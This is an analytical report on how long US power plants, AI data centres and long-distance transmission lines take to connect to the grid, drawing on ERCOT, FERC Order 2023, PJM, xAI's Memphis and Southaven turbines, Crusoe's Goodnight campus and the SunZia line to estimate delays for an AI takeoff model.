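### Texas connects plants before it upgrades the network

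Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority, and its operator, ERCOT, follows a rule called "connect and manage". ERCOT lets a new plant connect before the wider network is upgraded and, when lines are full, orders some plants to produce less (curtailment). Elsewhere, most developers ask for a service that lets their plant deliver power even when the grid is congested, and that often requires upgrades first.

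Similar projects face different connection rules in Texas than elsewhere, for reasons researchers did not control, which creates a natural experiment. For requests filed since 2010, Rand and colleagues found that reaching a connection agreement took an average of about 23 months in Texas and 36 months for full service elsewhere.

FERC's rules also offer an energy-only service, under which a plant accepts that it may have to cut its output. This resembles the Texas approach, but it took 35 months on average, only one month less than other requests, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*, the summary of a bill that would require a faster basic service, blames operators that study energy-only requests almost as thoroughly as the others and still charge for expensive upgrades.

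Texas also added more capacity, with about 43 GW of new generation between 2020 and 2024 according to the committee's summary, compared with 18 GW in PJM, whose grid is twice as large. Relative to grid size, Texas added almost five times as much. According to the same summary, Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country, which is more than the difference in study time alone.

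The connection rule does not explain the whole gap. Campbell and colleagues note that permits and siting are easier in Texas. Until 2026, electricity customers there also covered the connection costs that developers pay elsewhere, so fewer projects withdrew because of those costs. The comparison does not separate these causes. The energy-only result suggests that another region would gain little from offering a service with the same name if it kept its old studies.

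Developers in Texas can connect quickly, but they risk having to cut their output when lines are congested. Campbell and colleagues describe expected congestion as the biggest development risk behind project withdrawals there. A takeoff model that adopts the Texas timeline should therefore assume that each gigawatt of capacity delivers less energy until new lines open.

ERCOT had no backlog of studies in spring 2026, even with 453 GW of active requests, but this may not last because of two recent changes. Since January 2026, developers have had to pay connection costs above an allowance of $14 million or $20 million, depending on the voltage. ERCOT's staff also have to handle 232 GW of requests from large electricity users, and these requests need some of the same modelling work.

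### Group studies under Order 2023

FERC tried to speed up grid connections in the other regions with Order 2023, issued in July 2023. Operators used to study requests one at a time, in the order they arrived. They must now study them in groups, called clusters, and give priority to projects that are ready to proceed. Developers must pay larger deposits and show that they control 90% of the site when they apply. Operators face deadlines and financial penalties for late studies, whereas before they only had to make reasonable efforts. They must also publish maps of spare grid capacity so that developers can avoid crowded locations (ACORE, *Interconnection Barriers Continue and Fundamental Reforms are Needed*, 2026).

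In the substation example, A, B and C would split the $60 million equally under a group study, at $20 million each. If B withdraws, A and C still need the transformer, and each now owes $30 million. An extra $10 million is easier to bear than a sudden bill for $60 million, but the operator still has to recalculate the costs, and another developer may withdraw.

Group studies can also be slow. Every region under FERC's authority except New England had adopted them before the order took effect. MISO's were supposed to take about a year but took three to four. The projects in its 2022 group had more combined capacity than the region's peak demand, which made the computer model hard to solve and led to more restudies as projects withdrew.

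MISO has since capped the size of each group. The 2025 group reached its overall limit of about 78 GW, and another 31 GW had to wait for the next one. A cap should make each study faster, but a model that counts only the study time would leave out the time projects spend waiting to join a group.

The clearest change since the order is in the median time from request to withdrawal, which fell from 40 months in 2024 to 35 months in 2025 and 21 months in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi. Early withdrawals do less harm to other projects. But the median would also tend to fall once developers had withdrawn most of the old requests, even if they were not deciding any faster.

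Tax law is another likely cause of withdrawals. A July 2025 act phased out tax credits for wind and solar power, and withdrawals that year reached 733 GW by Zhang and Talley's count. The queue data can't show how many of those projects would have stayed in the queue with the credits.

The grid operators in California and Texas, along with SPP and MISO, also each signed connection agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. Order 2023 can't be the only reason, because Texas is exempt from it. Campbell and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that there was not yet strong evidence of faster connections. They wrote their review for Advanced Energy United, an industry group that wants further reform, but Berkeley Lab also considers it too early to judge the order's full effect.

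SPP is going further with a fixed entry fee. It will plan major upgrades in advance and charge each project a set price per megawatt to use them, so developers will know most of the cost before they apply. SPP expects to take 180 days from the close of applications to a signed agreement, compared with at least 12 months under its old process. The simulations in *An Empirical Analysis of the Interconnection Queue* support an entry fee, but the effect will depend on the price, which SPP had not yet set in June 2026.

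### Fast tracks for selected projects

While these reforms take effect, three operators have let some projects skip the ordinary queue. Campbell and colleagues describe four programmes:

| Operator and programme | Who can enter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MISO, Expedited Resource Addition Study | Projects that a state regulator or similar body certifies as needed | Up to 68 projects, in quarterly groups |
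| SPP, Expedited Resource Adequacy Study | Projects that utilities nominate to cover a shortage | 36 projects, 13.3 GW |
| PJM, Reliability Resource Initiative | Projects that PJM judges likely to open soon | 51 projects, 11.8 GW |
| PJM, Expedited Interconnection Track | Plants over 250 MW with state support | Up to 10 projects a year |

SPP's fast track does speed up the paperwork. SPP closed applications for it in October 2025 and began issuing agreements in late May 2026, less than eight months later. For its ordinary 2024 group, SPP closed applications in March 2025 and expected to issue agreements in May 2027, 26 months later.

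Whether the plants will open sooner is less certain. PJM's Reliability Resource Initiative chose projects for their readiness, but developers had already withdrawn 28% of the capacity by early 2026, a rate similar to the ordinary queue's. Faster studies also don't add capacity to the network. Nine of the projects faced connection bills of around $90 million or more, and one faced a bill of up to $1.3 billion.

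PJM promises a ten-month process under its newer Expedited Interconnection Track and requires plants to open within three years of applying. In October 2026 it approved two storage projects and a gas plant expansion, totalling 2.1 GW, which it expects to open by mid-2029 (Howland, 2026, *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*). The first ten projects in MISO's programme are scheduled to open between January 2027 and August 2028.

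The fast tracks may also delay other projects waiting to connect. MISO studies fast-track and ordinary projects in separate models, so its studies can assign the same spare capacity to both. Critics expect this to cause restudies, while MISO says the fast track will not directly affect the ordinary studies or their costs. FERC recorded in July 2026 that opponents had challenged its approval of the programme in the federal appeals court in Washington. Others object that the programmes favour gas plants and utilities over independent developers. Gas and other thermal plants make up 72% of the capacity in SPP's fast track.

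For a takeoff model, these programmes are evidence that an operator can study a few chosen projects in months, but not that it could study the whole queue that quickly. MISO's ordinary groups from 2022, 2023 and 2025 fell further behind almost every month in the first half of 2026. In November FERC approved a plan to speed up MISO's older groups, which total about 125 GW and would otherwise have faced more delay (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

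### PJM's restarted queue

PJM took the most drastic step in 2022, when it stopped reviewing new requests so that it could work through the more than 2,700 projects already waiting. The backlog fell from about 200 GW in 2023 to 29.7 GW by February 2026. Withdrawals probably account for most of the reduction, because in 2024 and 2025 alone developers withdrew about 151 GW of projects before reaching a connection agreement.

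PJM took about two years to process the first transition group. It finished the studies in September 2025 and offered agreements to 130 projects totaling 17.4 GW. The second group started with 450 projects, of which 172 withdrew during the first phase. PJM expects to send the rest their draft agreements in early 2027. It has largely kept to the schedule it published in 2022.

About 54 GW of projects in PJM had signed grid connection agreements by February 2026, but many still lacked permits, sites or equipment. Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* suggests that the more than 50 GW of solar, wind and batteries that can now connect may face the same obstacles.

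PJM opened its reformed process to new projects in 2026 and received 811 requests totaling 220 GW by the April deadline, almost half of it gas. PJM planned to start the studies in July and expects to issue agreements within one to two years. Its record during the transition makes that plausible, but this group is almost five times as large as the second transition group, which totaled 46 GW.

The restart can also make future waits look shorter than they were. PJM required developers who had applied under the old process in 2022 and 2023 to reapply as new projects, and it withdrew the requests of those who did not. Suppose a developer first applied in early 2022, reapplied in April 2026 and signs an agreement in April 2028. The developer will have waited about six years, but a dataset that measures from the new application will record two.

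## Data centres: connecting to the grid or building around it

AI data centres also need grid connections, but they join a different queue from the power plants that Order 2023 and *Queued Up* cover. A company that wants to draw several hundred megawatts usually applies to the local utility, whose rules depend on the state.

A power plant can connect to a crowded line if the grid operator can order it to produce less, as in Texas, but data centre operators usually expect full power at every hour. The grid therefore needs both the lines to reach a data centre and enough power plants to supply it.

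The end of the wait is harder to define because a utility can supply the power in stages. Suppose a company applies for 300 MW in 2026, and its supply reaches 100 MW in 2028, 200 MW in 2029 and the full amount in 2031. It has waited two years for its first power and five years for all of it.

Public records rarely contain such dates. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, publishes its queue of large consumers only as totals in slide decks. *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, published by the independent website lli-radar, takes its numbers from 30 of these decks. The totals show how much power these consumers have requested, but not how long any of them waited.

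Virginia has the country's largest data centre market, and its main utility, Dominion, has 70 GW of requests from large consumers. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that Google has told the state regulator Dominion would need about 233 substations to connect them all. Dominion studies the requests one after another, and the governor's energy office wants it to study them in groups. The size of the queue suggests long waits, but estimating them in years would require knowing how much Dominion connects each year. A wait that a utility quotes to a customer is a forecast, so it can't replace a measured duration.

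### The Texas queue

In June 2026, large consumers in Texas were asking to connect about 474 GW of demand, about 90% of it for data centres, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to the state senate. The 474 GW total is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand of 85.5 GW, set in August 2023 (ABC13, *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*).

| Stage in the Texas queue | Date | GW |
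|---|---|---|
| Requested | June 2026 | 474 |
| Eligible for the first group study | July 2026 | About 205 |
| Approved to start drawing power | March 2026 | 9.0 |
| Observed in operation | March 2026 | 3.9 |

The last two rows are figures that lli-radar extracted from ERCOT's documents. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) explains that the operating figure is based on the highest consumption observed, even if different projects peaked at different times. A data centre that has connected but not yet installed all its chips therefore counts for less than its approved capacity.

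Operating capacity is less than 1% of requested capacity, but this is not a completion rate, because most requests are too recent to have completed the process. ERCOT's queue held about 38 GW in September 2022, and in March 2026 alone it added 137 submissions totalling about 140 GW.

Many of the requests are also at a very early stage. At the end of July, 315 projects with about 274 GW had no study that qualified them for the first group. ERCOT planned to check a sample of the others for evidence such as land agreements and purchase orders for equipment.

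ERCOT used to study each large consumer separately. According to ABC13, that process was designed for 40 to 50 projects and could not handle 225 new requests. In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, approved group studies like those used for power plants. ERCOT (2026) says it is the first US grid operator to use them for large consumers.

ERCOT will tell each project in the first group, called Batch Zero, how much power it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032 and what it must pay. Developers must post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500 MW data centre. Projects that missed the July deadlines must wait for the next group.

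ERCOT planned to start the Batch Zero study by 2 September, on a timetable that ran to April 2027. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, and ERCOT postponed the next phase until the audit was complete, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. Most of the projects in the queue in late 2025 had been aiming to start by the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*.

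### Federal rules

FERC has started to regulate how large consumers connect in the regions under its authority, but it has not written a national rule. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked it to consider one in October 2025. In an April 2026 order, FERC (2026) said it had since told PJM to write transparent rules for consumers that share a site with a power plant, and had approved a new SPP process for very large consumers.

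On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to show that their rules serve large consumers adequately, or to revise them. They had 60 days to respond. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding* (2026), FERC wants the operators to speed up studies, protect other customers from the costs, offer new services to consumers that can reduce their demand, and accommodate data centres with their own power plants.

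Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that separate orders expose FERC to less litigation than a national rule like Order 2023 would. But they leave developers facing different rules in each region. The docket for a national rule was still open in late August, according to Insight Engine's *Interconnection Of Large Loads To The Interstate Transmission System*.

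MISO was one of the first to respond. In July it announced a fast study process for large consumers and the power plants dedicated to them, along with a service that does not guarantee power at all times.

States can also add delays. In the same month, New York paused issuing some environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres, the largest type, for up to a year while it writes standards for them.

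### Gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data centre

A company can avoid waiting for the grid by generating its own power. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, did this at Colossus, a data centre in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. A company called Phoenix bought the factory in December 2023, and the public announcement followed on 5 June 2024, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter by infrastructureresearch.

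Musk said on 2 September 2024 that the cluster of 100,000 chips had come online that weekend and had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). That implies work started around the beginning of May, a month before the project was announced. The shorter figure of 19 days covers only the time from the arrival of the first rack of computers to the start of training, according to Lockwood.

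The grid could not supply the cluster that quickly. The site had 8 MW of grid power when it opened in July 2024, and the city utility raised this to 50 MW over the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*. Experts estimated that 100,000 chips would need 155 MW. xAI made up the difference with portable gas turbines. It installed 35 without permits, according to *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), a statement by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project.

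On 1 May 2025 xAI was drawing 150 MW from the grid through a new substation, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The turbines therefore let xAI run the full cluster up to eight months earlier than the grid would have. The gain was modest because the grid connection was also quick. According to infrastructureresearch, the utility committed to the 150 MW in July 2024, less than ten months before the Chamber reported the connection.

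The second stage was slower. The Chamber expected another substation to connect in autumn 2025, but according to infrastructureresearch, the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies the city, approved the next 150 MW in February 2026.

The Clean Air Act requires a large source of pollution to get an air permit before construction or operation. In Memphis, more than 30 turbines ran without one under an exemption for equipment that stays no longer than 364 days, according to the Tri-State Defender. The opponents' lawyers argued that the turbines still needed permits. The county health department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines on 2 July 2025, ten months after Musk's announcement.

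Two weeks later, the civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group appealed against the permit (NAACP, 2025). The local air pollution board upheld it by six votes to one in December. xAI told the local television station WREG that it had decommissioned the temporary turbines and was running only those the permit allowed.

### The second power plant, in Mississippi

xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2, the larger successor to Colossus, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it bought a former power plant in mid-2025. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* attributes the choice of site to opposition in Memphis.

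In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permits, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP later alleged in its complaint that xAI installed turbines between August and December 2025 and had at least 27 by April 2026, with a total capacity of at least 495 MW (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The number without permits had reached 59 by July 2026, according to regulators' emails described in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state also issued a permit for 41 turbines at the site, which the NAACP appealed.

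The lawsuit has moved much more slowly than the construction. The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026) gives the dates. The NAACP sent the legally required notice on 13 February 2026, sued on 14 April and asked for an emergency order against the turbines on 6 May. In June the Justice Department tried to end the case, partly on national security grounds.

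Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October to let the department end the case, and on 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss it. She found that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. Neither ruling decided whether xAI must pay penalties or stop the turbines. By then, the first turbines had been on site for more than a year.

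The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation that lasted a year would cost up to $45 million, and if the court counted each of 27 turbines separately, the total could reach $1.2 billion. A company racing to train AI models might accept the lower figure to start early. A shutdown order would be a greater threat, because the company would lose the power it had obtained by skipping the wait.

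A takeoff model can represent this kind of bypass as a shorter delay plus some probability that the plant later has to close or reduce its output. Modellers shouldn't assume that every company can do the same. If other courts follow Brown's reading, a state regulator's exemption for turbines on trailers will offer much less protection.

### Crusoe and the Goodnight wind farm

Crusoe, a data centre developer, found a way to use an existing grid connection. Its Goodnight campus in the Texas Panhandle, a joint project with Google, includes two data centres of about 260 MW each that will share the connection of Goodnight Wind, a 265.5 MW wind farm that opened in 2024. The data centres will use the wind farm's output directly and draw from the grid when there is too little wind.

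Companies in Texas once only had to register such an arrangement, according to Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas' co-location test case*. ERCOT began requiring a study in 2022. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, also requires the Public Utility Commission's approval when a new consumer of at least 75 MW joins an existing stand-alone power plant. ERCOT has 120 days for its study, and the commission then has 60 days to decide, according to the Texas Register.

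These two cases have public start and end dates, unlike the projects in ERCOT's totals. Crusoe applied for the first data centre in late October 2025, and the commission approved it unanimously on 23 April 2026 (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*). The second application took 196 days, from 9 January to 24 July 2026. Both took about six months, close to the 180 days the rules allow.

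The commission attached strict conditions. In a grid emergency, the data centres must stop drawing power from the grid within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, and the wind farm must make all its capacity available to other customers. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when it can. The data centres are not paid for shutting down and cannot join the programmes that pay other consumers to reduce their demand. The conditions also bind future owners, and the owners must apply for a review after three to five years.

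Both data centres have to shut down, which removes 525.5 MW of demand to free at most 265.5 MW of wind power. Crusoe and Ensign Infrastructure, which took over this part of the campus, objected that this counted the same wind farm twice. The commission replied that if only one data centre shut down, the other would use the wind power before it reached the grid. Crusoe also warned that shutting down within 30 minutes could damage servers and destroy unfinished computations. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that developers accept in exchange for a faster connection.

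The conditions may make on-site generation necessary again. After the second decision, Chris Talley, co-founder of the data service GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn that such arrangements now essentially require full backup capacity, according to Construction Dive. Talley later cautioned that this was an untested assumption. Amazon's application for a data centre of up to 1,200 MW beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas already includes full backup capacity. Crusoe is building 933 MW of gas turbines for another part of the Goodnight campus, with no grid connection.

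The table sets out what each project avoided and what it took on instead.

| Project | Wait avoided | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI turbines, Memphis | Up to eight months for full grid power | A permit dispute while the site was running |
| xAI turbines, Southaven | A large grid connection and an air permit before construction | A federal lawsuit, with possible penalties and a shutdown |
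| Crusoe's shared wind farm connection | The ordinary queue for large consumers | A six-month review, unpaid shutdowns and perhaps the purchase of full backup power |
| Crusoe's off-grid turbines | Any grid connection | Turbine deliveries, and no grid supply if the turbines fail |

The avoided wait is known only for Memphis, because xAI later connected that site to the grid. For the other sites, a modeler has to estimate how long a grid connection would have taken, and the Texas and Virginia totals are little help in doing so.

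### How long construction takes

Developers can build the data centre itself quickly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that xAI built in six months at Colossus 2 what had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI reached 200 MW in that time.

These figures cover only a few well-funded projects, so they are closer to the fastest possible times than to an industry median. The 122 days for the first Colossus are even less typical, because xAI moved into an existing factory. For a new AI data centre of a few hundred megawatts, a takeoff model can reasonably use a range of 6 to 15 months, with the lower end only for companies that have the site, equipment and workers ready.

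At those speeds, the wait for grid power is likely to determine when a data centre can open. A data centre started in July 2026, at the deadline for Batch Zero, would be finished between January and October 2027. The earliest power that ERCOT planned to allocate in that study is for 2028, and the audit may delay it further. If robots halved the construction time, the finished building would wait longer for power, unless the company could also get its own turbines sooner.

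## Long-distance transmission lines

A data centre that relies on remote wind or solar farms usually needs new power lines, while one with its own gas turbines can do without them. The farms may have to wait for their lines. Ansolabehere, Bergquist and colleagues (2024) write in *How Grid Projects Get Stuck* that a long line can take ten years to site, permit and build, while the wind or solar farm that feeds it takes one to three years to build.

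SunZia's developer proposed the 550-mile line from central New Mexico to Arizona in 2006, and it became fully operational about 20 years later, in June 2026. It carries power from a 3,650 MW wind farm, the largest in North America according to *How the biggest renewable energy project in US history finally got built* (Herschander, 2026). The line and wind farm together cost $11 billion, according to *Biggest ever US clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades* (Miami Herald, 2026).

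### SunZia, 2006 to 2026

| Period | Years | What the project was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to May 2009 | About 3 | First plans, the federal application and the notice of intent |
| May 2009 to June 2013 | 4.0 | The first EIS |
| June 2013 to January 2015 | 1.6 | An agreement with the military, then the record of decision |
| January 2015 to March 2020 | 5.2 | The right-of-way grant, New Mexico's approval and a better route |
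| March 2020 to June 2021 | 1.2 | Updates to the new application and a second notice of intent |
| June 2021 to May 2023 | 2.0 | The second EIS and record of decision |
| May to September 2023 | 0.3 | The amended right-of-way and the remaining permits |
| September 2023 to June 2026 | 2.8 | Construction and testing |

The project company applied to the Bureau of Land Management for a right-of-way in 2008, because about a third of the route crossed the bureau's land. The bureau published its notice of intent in May 2009. In 2011 the Obama administration chose SunZia as one of seven power lines that would get faster federal coordination, but the decision still took more than three years.

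A dispute with the military took up much of that time. The route passed near the Army's White Sands Missile Range. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, who supported the line throughout, gives the dates in a chronology, *Work to Deliver on the Promise of the SunZia Transmission Project*. The Defense Department accepted the bureau's preferred route in May 2011, on condition that part of it moved north, but range officials kept asking for other routes. After the draft EIS came out in May 2012, the department reversed its position, saying the line would interfere with missile tests.

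The bureau published the final EIS in June 2013 anyway. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, then studied how the range could adapt its tests, and in May 2014 the two departments agreed that the company would bury five miles of the line. The bureau wrote an extra environmental assessment for the buried sections and signed the record of decision in January 2015. The project manager called the military agreement the last hurdle, according to T&D World's *SunZia Receives Key Federal Permit To Build Transmission Project* (2015). The decision came 19 months after the final EIS, compared with a median of under three months for all EISs, so the dispute probably added more than a year to the first review.

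The bureau did not issue the right-of-way grant until September 2016. The company also needed New Mexico's approval for the line's location. The state's Public Regulation Commission unanimously rejected the application. Heinrich dates the rejection to 2017, but Energize Weekly's *New Mexico regulators OK 2,200-MW wind project covering 300,000 acres* (2018) dates it to September 2018. The Durango Herald reported that the application lacked the information needed to judge the effects on communities along the route. A hearing examiner had found that the developers had not properly researched zoning and land-use rules. The company was free to apply again.

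The following month, the same commission approved a 2,200 MW wind project that would connect to SunZia. The project's owner, Pattern Energy, expected to finish it by the end of 2020. SunZia carried no power until 2026.

### The second review

The 2014 compromise had allowed the first approval to go ahead, but in March 2020 the company asked the Bureau of Land Management to change the resulting route. The bureau's *Record of Decision* (2023) lists several reasons: the military still had concerns, burying the line was expensive, the company was having trouble getting permission to cross private land, and another developer had built a new line nearby that SunZia could run alongside.

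The new route avoided the range's testing area and crossed a national wildlife refuge along existing power line corridors. It also helped win over birding groups, according to Storrow (2026), in *Largest US renewable project begins generating electricity*. Heinrich reports that the company studied sandhill cranes and moved the line to reduce the danger to them.

The Interior Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Advances SunZia Southwest Transmission Project* notes that the second review took less than two years from the notice of intent to the decision. But the company had applied 14 months before the notice and updated its application in the meantime, so the wait from the first application to the decision was just over three years. The second review was also narrower than the first, covering four changes to the project and relying on the 2013 EIS for the rest of the route.

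The individual steps ran only a few weeks late. The Permitting Dashboard, a federal website that tracks large projects, shows the draft EIS came out 24 days after its target date and the final EIS 35 days after its own. The bureau had to revise the final EIS to account for "blowout", the distance wind can push the wires sideways, on the routes across the refuge. It then considered nine letters of protest and signed the decision in May 2023.

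State and federal reviews overlapped more this time. Arizona's regulator approved the project unanimously on 9 November 2022, according to Western Resource Advocates (2022), a conservation group that supported it. According to T&D World's *SunZia Transmission Project Receives Key Approvals in Arizona and New Mexico* (2022), that completed Arizona's permits six months before the federal decision. Pattern Energy had bought the line in July 2022, so one company owned both the line and the wind farm that would use it.

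### From approval to operation

The company still needed a notice to proceed. Under the record of decision, the bureau would issue one only after the company had every other permission it needed, including those from states, counties and private landowners. Construction therefore had to wait for the slowest approval. The Permitting Dashboard's *Permitting Action Modification History* shows that the bureau granted the amended right-of-way on 15 June 2023, seven weeks after its original target. The last federal permit followed on 24 August, according to the Dashboard's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project* (2021).

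Construction of SunZia began in September 2023, after the Interior Department issued two limited notices to proceed. Construction took two years and nine months, or about 14% of the time since 2006. Pattern Energy's *SunZia comes online, transforming power delivery in the United States* (2026) describes the project as on time and on budget, although the federal dashboard listed a planned opening in 2025.

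California's grid operator also needed a way for a line outside its territory to join its system without charging all its customers for it. In 2024, FERC approved an arrangement in which the power plants that use the line pay for it and recover the cost from their own customers (Millar, in *New SunZia transmission line is a plus for reliability and affordability*). This approval did not delay the project, because the line was still under construction.

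The Tohono O'odham Nation, the San Carlos Apache Tribe and two conservation groups also sued the Interior Department in 2024 over the San Pedro Valley in Arizona (*Tohono O'Odham Nation v. United States Department of the Interior*). They argued that the department had let construction begin before it met its obligations under a 2014 agreement, which let the bureau finish identifying historic sites after it approved the route. Postponing the survey took work out of the environmental review, but it also delayed the dispute until crews were ready to build.

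The district court refused to stop construction and later dismissed the case. An appeals court revived it on 27 May 2025, ruling that the plaintiffs had sued in time, according to Bloomberg Law's *SunZia Transmission Case Survives Timing Issue on Appeal* (2025). By then the line had been under construction for 20 months. The case was still open when the first power reached California in spring 2026. The lawsuit added nothing to the 20 years, though the owner still faces some legal risk.

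The longest stretch of SunZia's history, six years and four months, fell between the first record of decision and the second notice of intent, when no environmental impact statement was in progress. Datasets on environmental reviews leave this gap out. *Contextualizing electric transmission permitting* (Manitius, Cavert and Kelly, 2024) gives SunZia a review time of 7.6 years, the sum of its two reviews, but 14 years passed between the first notice of intent and the second record of decision. A modeler who used 7.6 years as SunZia's permitting delay would miss almost half of it.

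AI could have shortened some of that gap. For example, the developers could have researched zoning along 500 miles of route much faster, and New Mexico might then have approved their application in 2018. It's harder to see how AI would have settled the argument between the Army and the Interior Department, since each had its own use for the land.

### Lines with different strategies

For a study published by MIT, Ansolabehere and colleagues interviewed developers, regulators and opponents of three other lines. Each developer tried a different way to avoid conflict.

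| Line | Strategy | Start | Main obstacle | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway West, Wyoming to the Oregon border | Two utilities, mostly public land | 2007 | Protected bird habitat | First part in service in 2020, last part not before 2030 |
| Grain Belt Express, Kansas to Indiana | An independent company, mostly private land | 2011 | Regulators and courts in two states | Not started by June 2024 |
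| New England Clean Energy Connect, Quebec to Maine | A state tender, partly along existing lines | 2017 | Rival power companies and a referendum | Under way by 2021, stopped, restarted in 2023 |

The study concludes that all three lines took roughly 15 years to reach construction, whatever the strategy, but "more than ten years" would be a safer summary of its own dates. Part of Gateway West was already in service 13 years after the proposal, and the New England line restarted construction only six years after the tender. The New England case comes closer to 15 years if it is counted from Northern Pass, an earlier attempt to bring power from Quebec. Its developers proposed it in 2010 and won federal approval in 2017, after a review of nearly seven years, but New Hampshire then refused a permit. Massachusetts, which wanted the power, chose the route through Maine, where construction restarted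 in 2023, 13 years after Northern Pass was proposed.

Gateway West's developers used public land to avoid forcing private owners to sell. They had few problems with landowners, but one section crossed a conservation area for birds of prey. The Bureau of Land Management postponed its decision on that section in 2013. The developers proposed another route in 2014, which restarted much of the process. Congress authorized a route in 2017, the bureau approved it in 2018, and environmental groups sued.

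Grain Belt Express would run about 800 miles, mostly across farmland, and needed approval from four states. Kansas took seven months and Indiana six. Missouri refused twice, first because it saw too little benefit for the state and then because some counties had not agreed. It approved the line in 2019, after the state's supreme court ruled that the company did not need the counties' consent. Illinois approved the line in 2015, but a court cancelled the approval in 2018 because the company did not yet own any lines in the state and so was not a public utility. The Illinois legislature changed the law in 2021, and the state's regulator approved the line again in March 2023, 12 years after the first application in Kansas.

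A line that crosses several states has to wait for the slowest one to approve it, and each extra state adds another chance of refusal. If each of four states independently approved 80% of lines at the first attempt, only 41% of lines crossing all four would avoid a refusal. Boling and Gimre (2024), in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Overcoming Barriers to Federal Transmission Permitting*, recommended that Congress let FERC approve important lines that cross several states. The December 2026 permitting act widened federal authority over some interstate lines, but no line has yet gone through the new process.

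The New England line had all its state and federal approvals by January 2021, but still had to stop after nearly 60% of Maine's voters supported a ban that November. The two sides together spent more than $100 million on the campaign. Companies that owned gas and nuclear plants paid for much of the opposition, since cheap hydropower would reduce their income. Maine's highest court ruled in 2022 that applying the ban to this project would violate the developers' rights, and the developers won again in court in spring 2023. Ansolabehere and colleagues estimate that the rival companies delayed the line by at least two years. The line's expected cost rose from $1 billion to about $1.5 billion.

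An industrial boom would create more conflicts of this kind. A new line that brings cheap power to a region lowers the income of the power plants already there, so their owners have reason to pay for lawsuits and campaigns against it. Their potential losses grow with the value of the line.

### Texas planned its lines together

Texas planned and built about 3,600 miles of lines to its windy regions between 2005 and 2014 for $6.9 billion. In 2005 the legislature told the state regulator to choose zones for wind power and plan lines to them. After several years of consultation, the regulator picked five zones, and the grid operator, ERCOT, drew up four possible networks. The regulator chose one designed for about 11.6 GW of additional wind power. Companies had to present 20 to 30 alternative routes and layouts at public meetings before they applied for permits. All the lines were in service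 nine years after the law and about six years after ERCOT submitted its plans.

Ansolabehere and colleagues give the early consultation much of the credit. Neither the regulator nor ERCOT had promised investors a particular route, so they could still change their plans when people objected. In Maine, by contrast, residents first heard about the line after the company had settled most of the details.

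Other differences probably mattered at least as much. One regulator could approve the Texas lines, whereas Grain Belt Express needed approval from four. Texas had also committed to the whole programme before disputes over individual routes began, so opponents could get a line rerouted but had little chance of stopping it. SunZia and Grain Belt Express had to prove to each state that the state needed the line. The study has only one fast case, so it can't separate the effects of these differences.

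For a takeoff model, the Texas programme is a reasonable guide to what a government can achieve within its own borders when it decides early. The programme still took nine years, much longer than it takes to build a data centre, and it began when political support for wind power was strong.

### Most new lines are short

SunZia and the three lines in the MIT study are well known because they were delayed. Manitius and colleagues compared 947 new lines that opened in the United States between 2010 and 2020 with 33 lines that had an environmental impact statement in progress or completed in the same decade. They left out lines shorter than five miles, upgrades of existing lines and four cancelled projects.

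| | All new lines | Lines with an EIS |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 947 | 33 |
| Median length (miles) | 15 | 144 |
| Mean length (miles) | 26 | 192 |
| Share in California's grid region or the western states without a regional operator | 12% | 64% |

Most new lines therefore never need an EIS. Manitius and colleagues calculate that the 33 lines make up 3.5% of new lines but 26% of new miles. The 26% compares the length of all 33 lines, including SunZia, where construction had not begun, with the length of the lines that had opened by 2020. In the study's list of projects, only 18 of the 33 lines were complete by 2020, and they add up to about 2,100 miles, or 9% of the miles opened by then.

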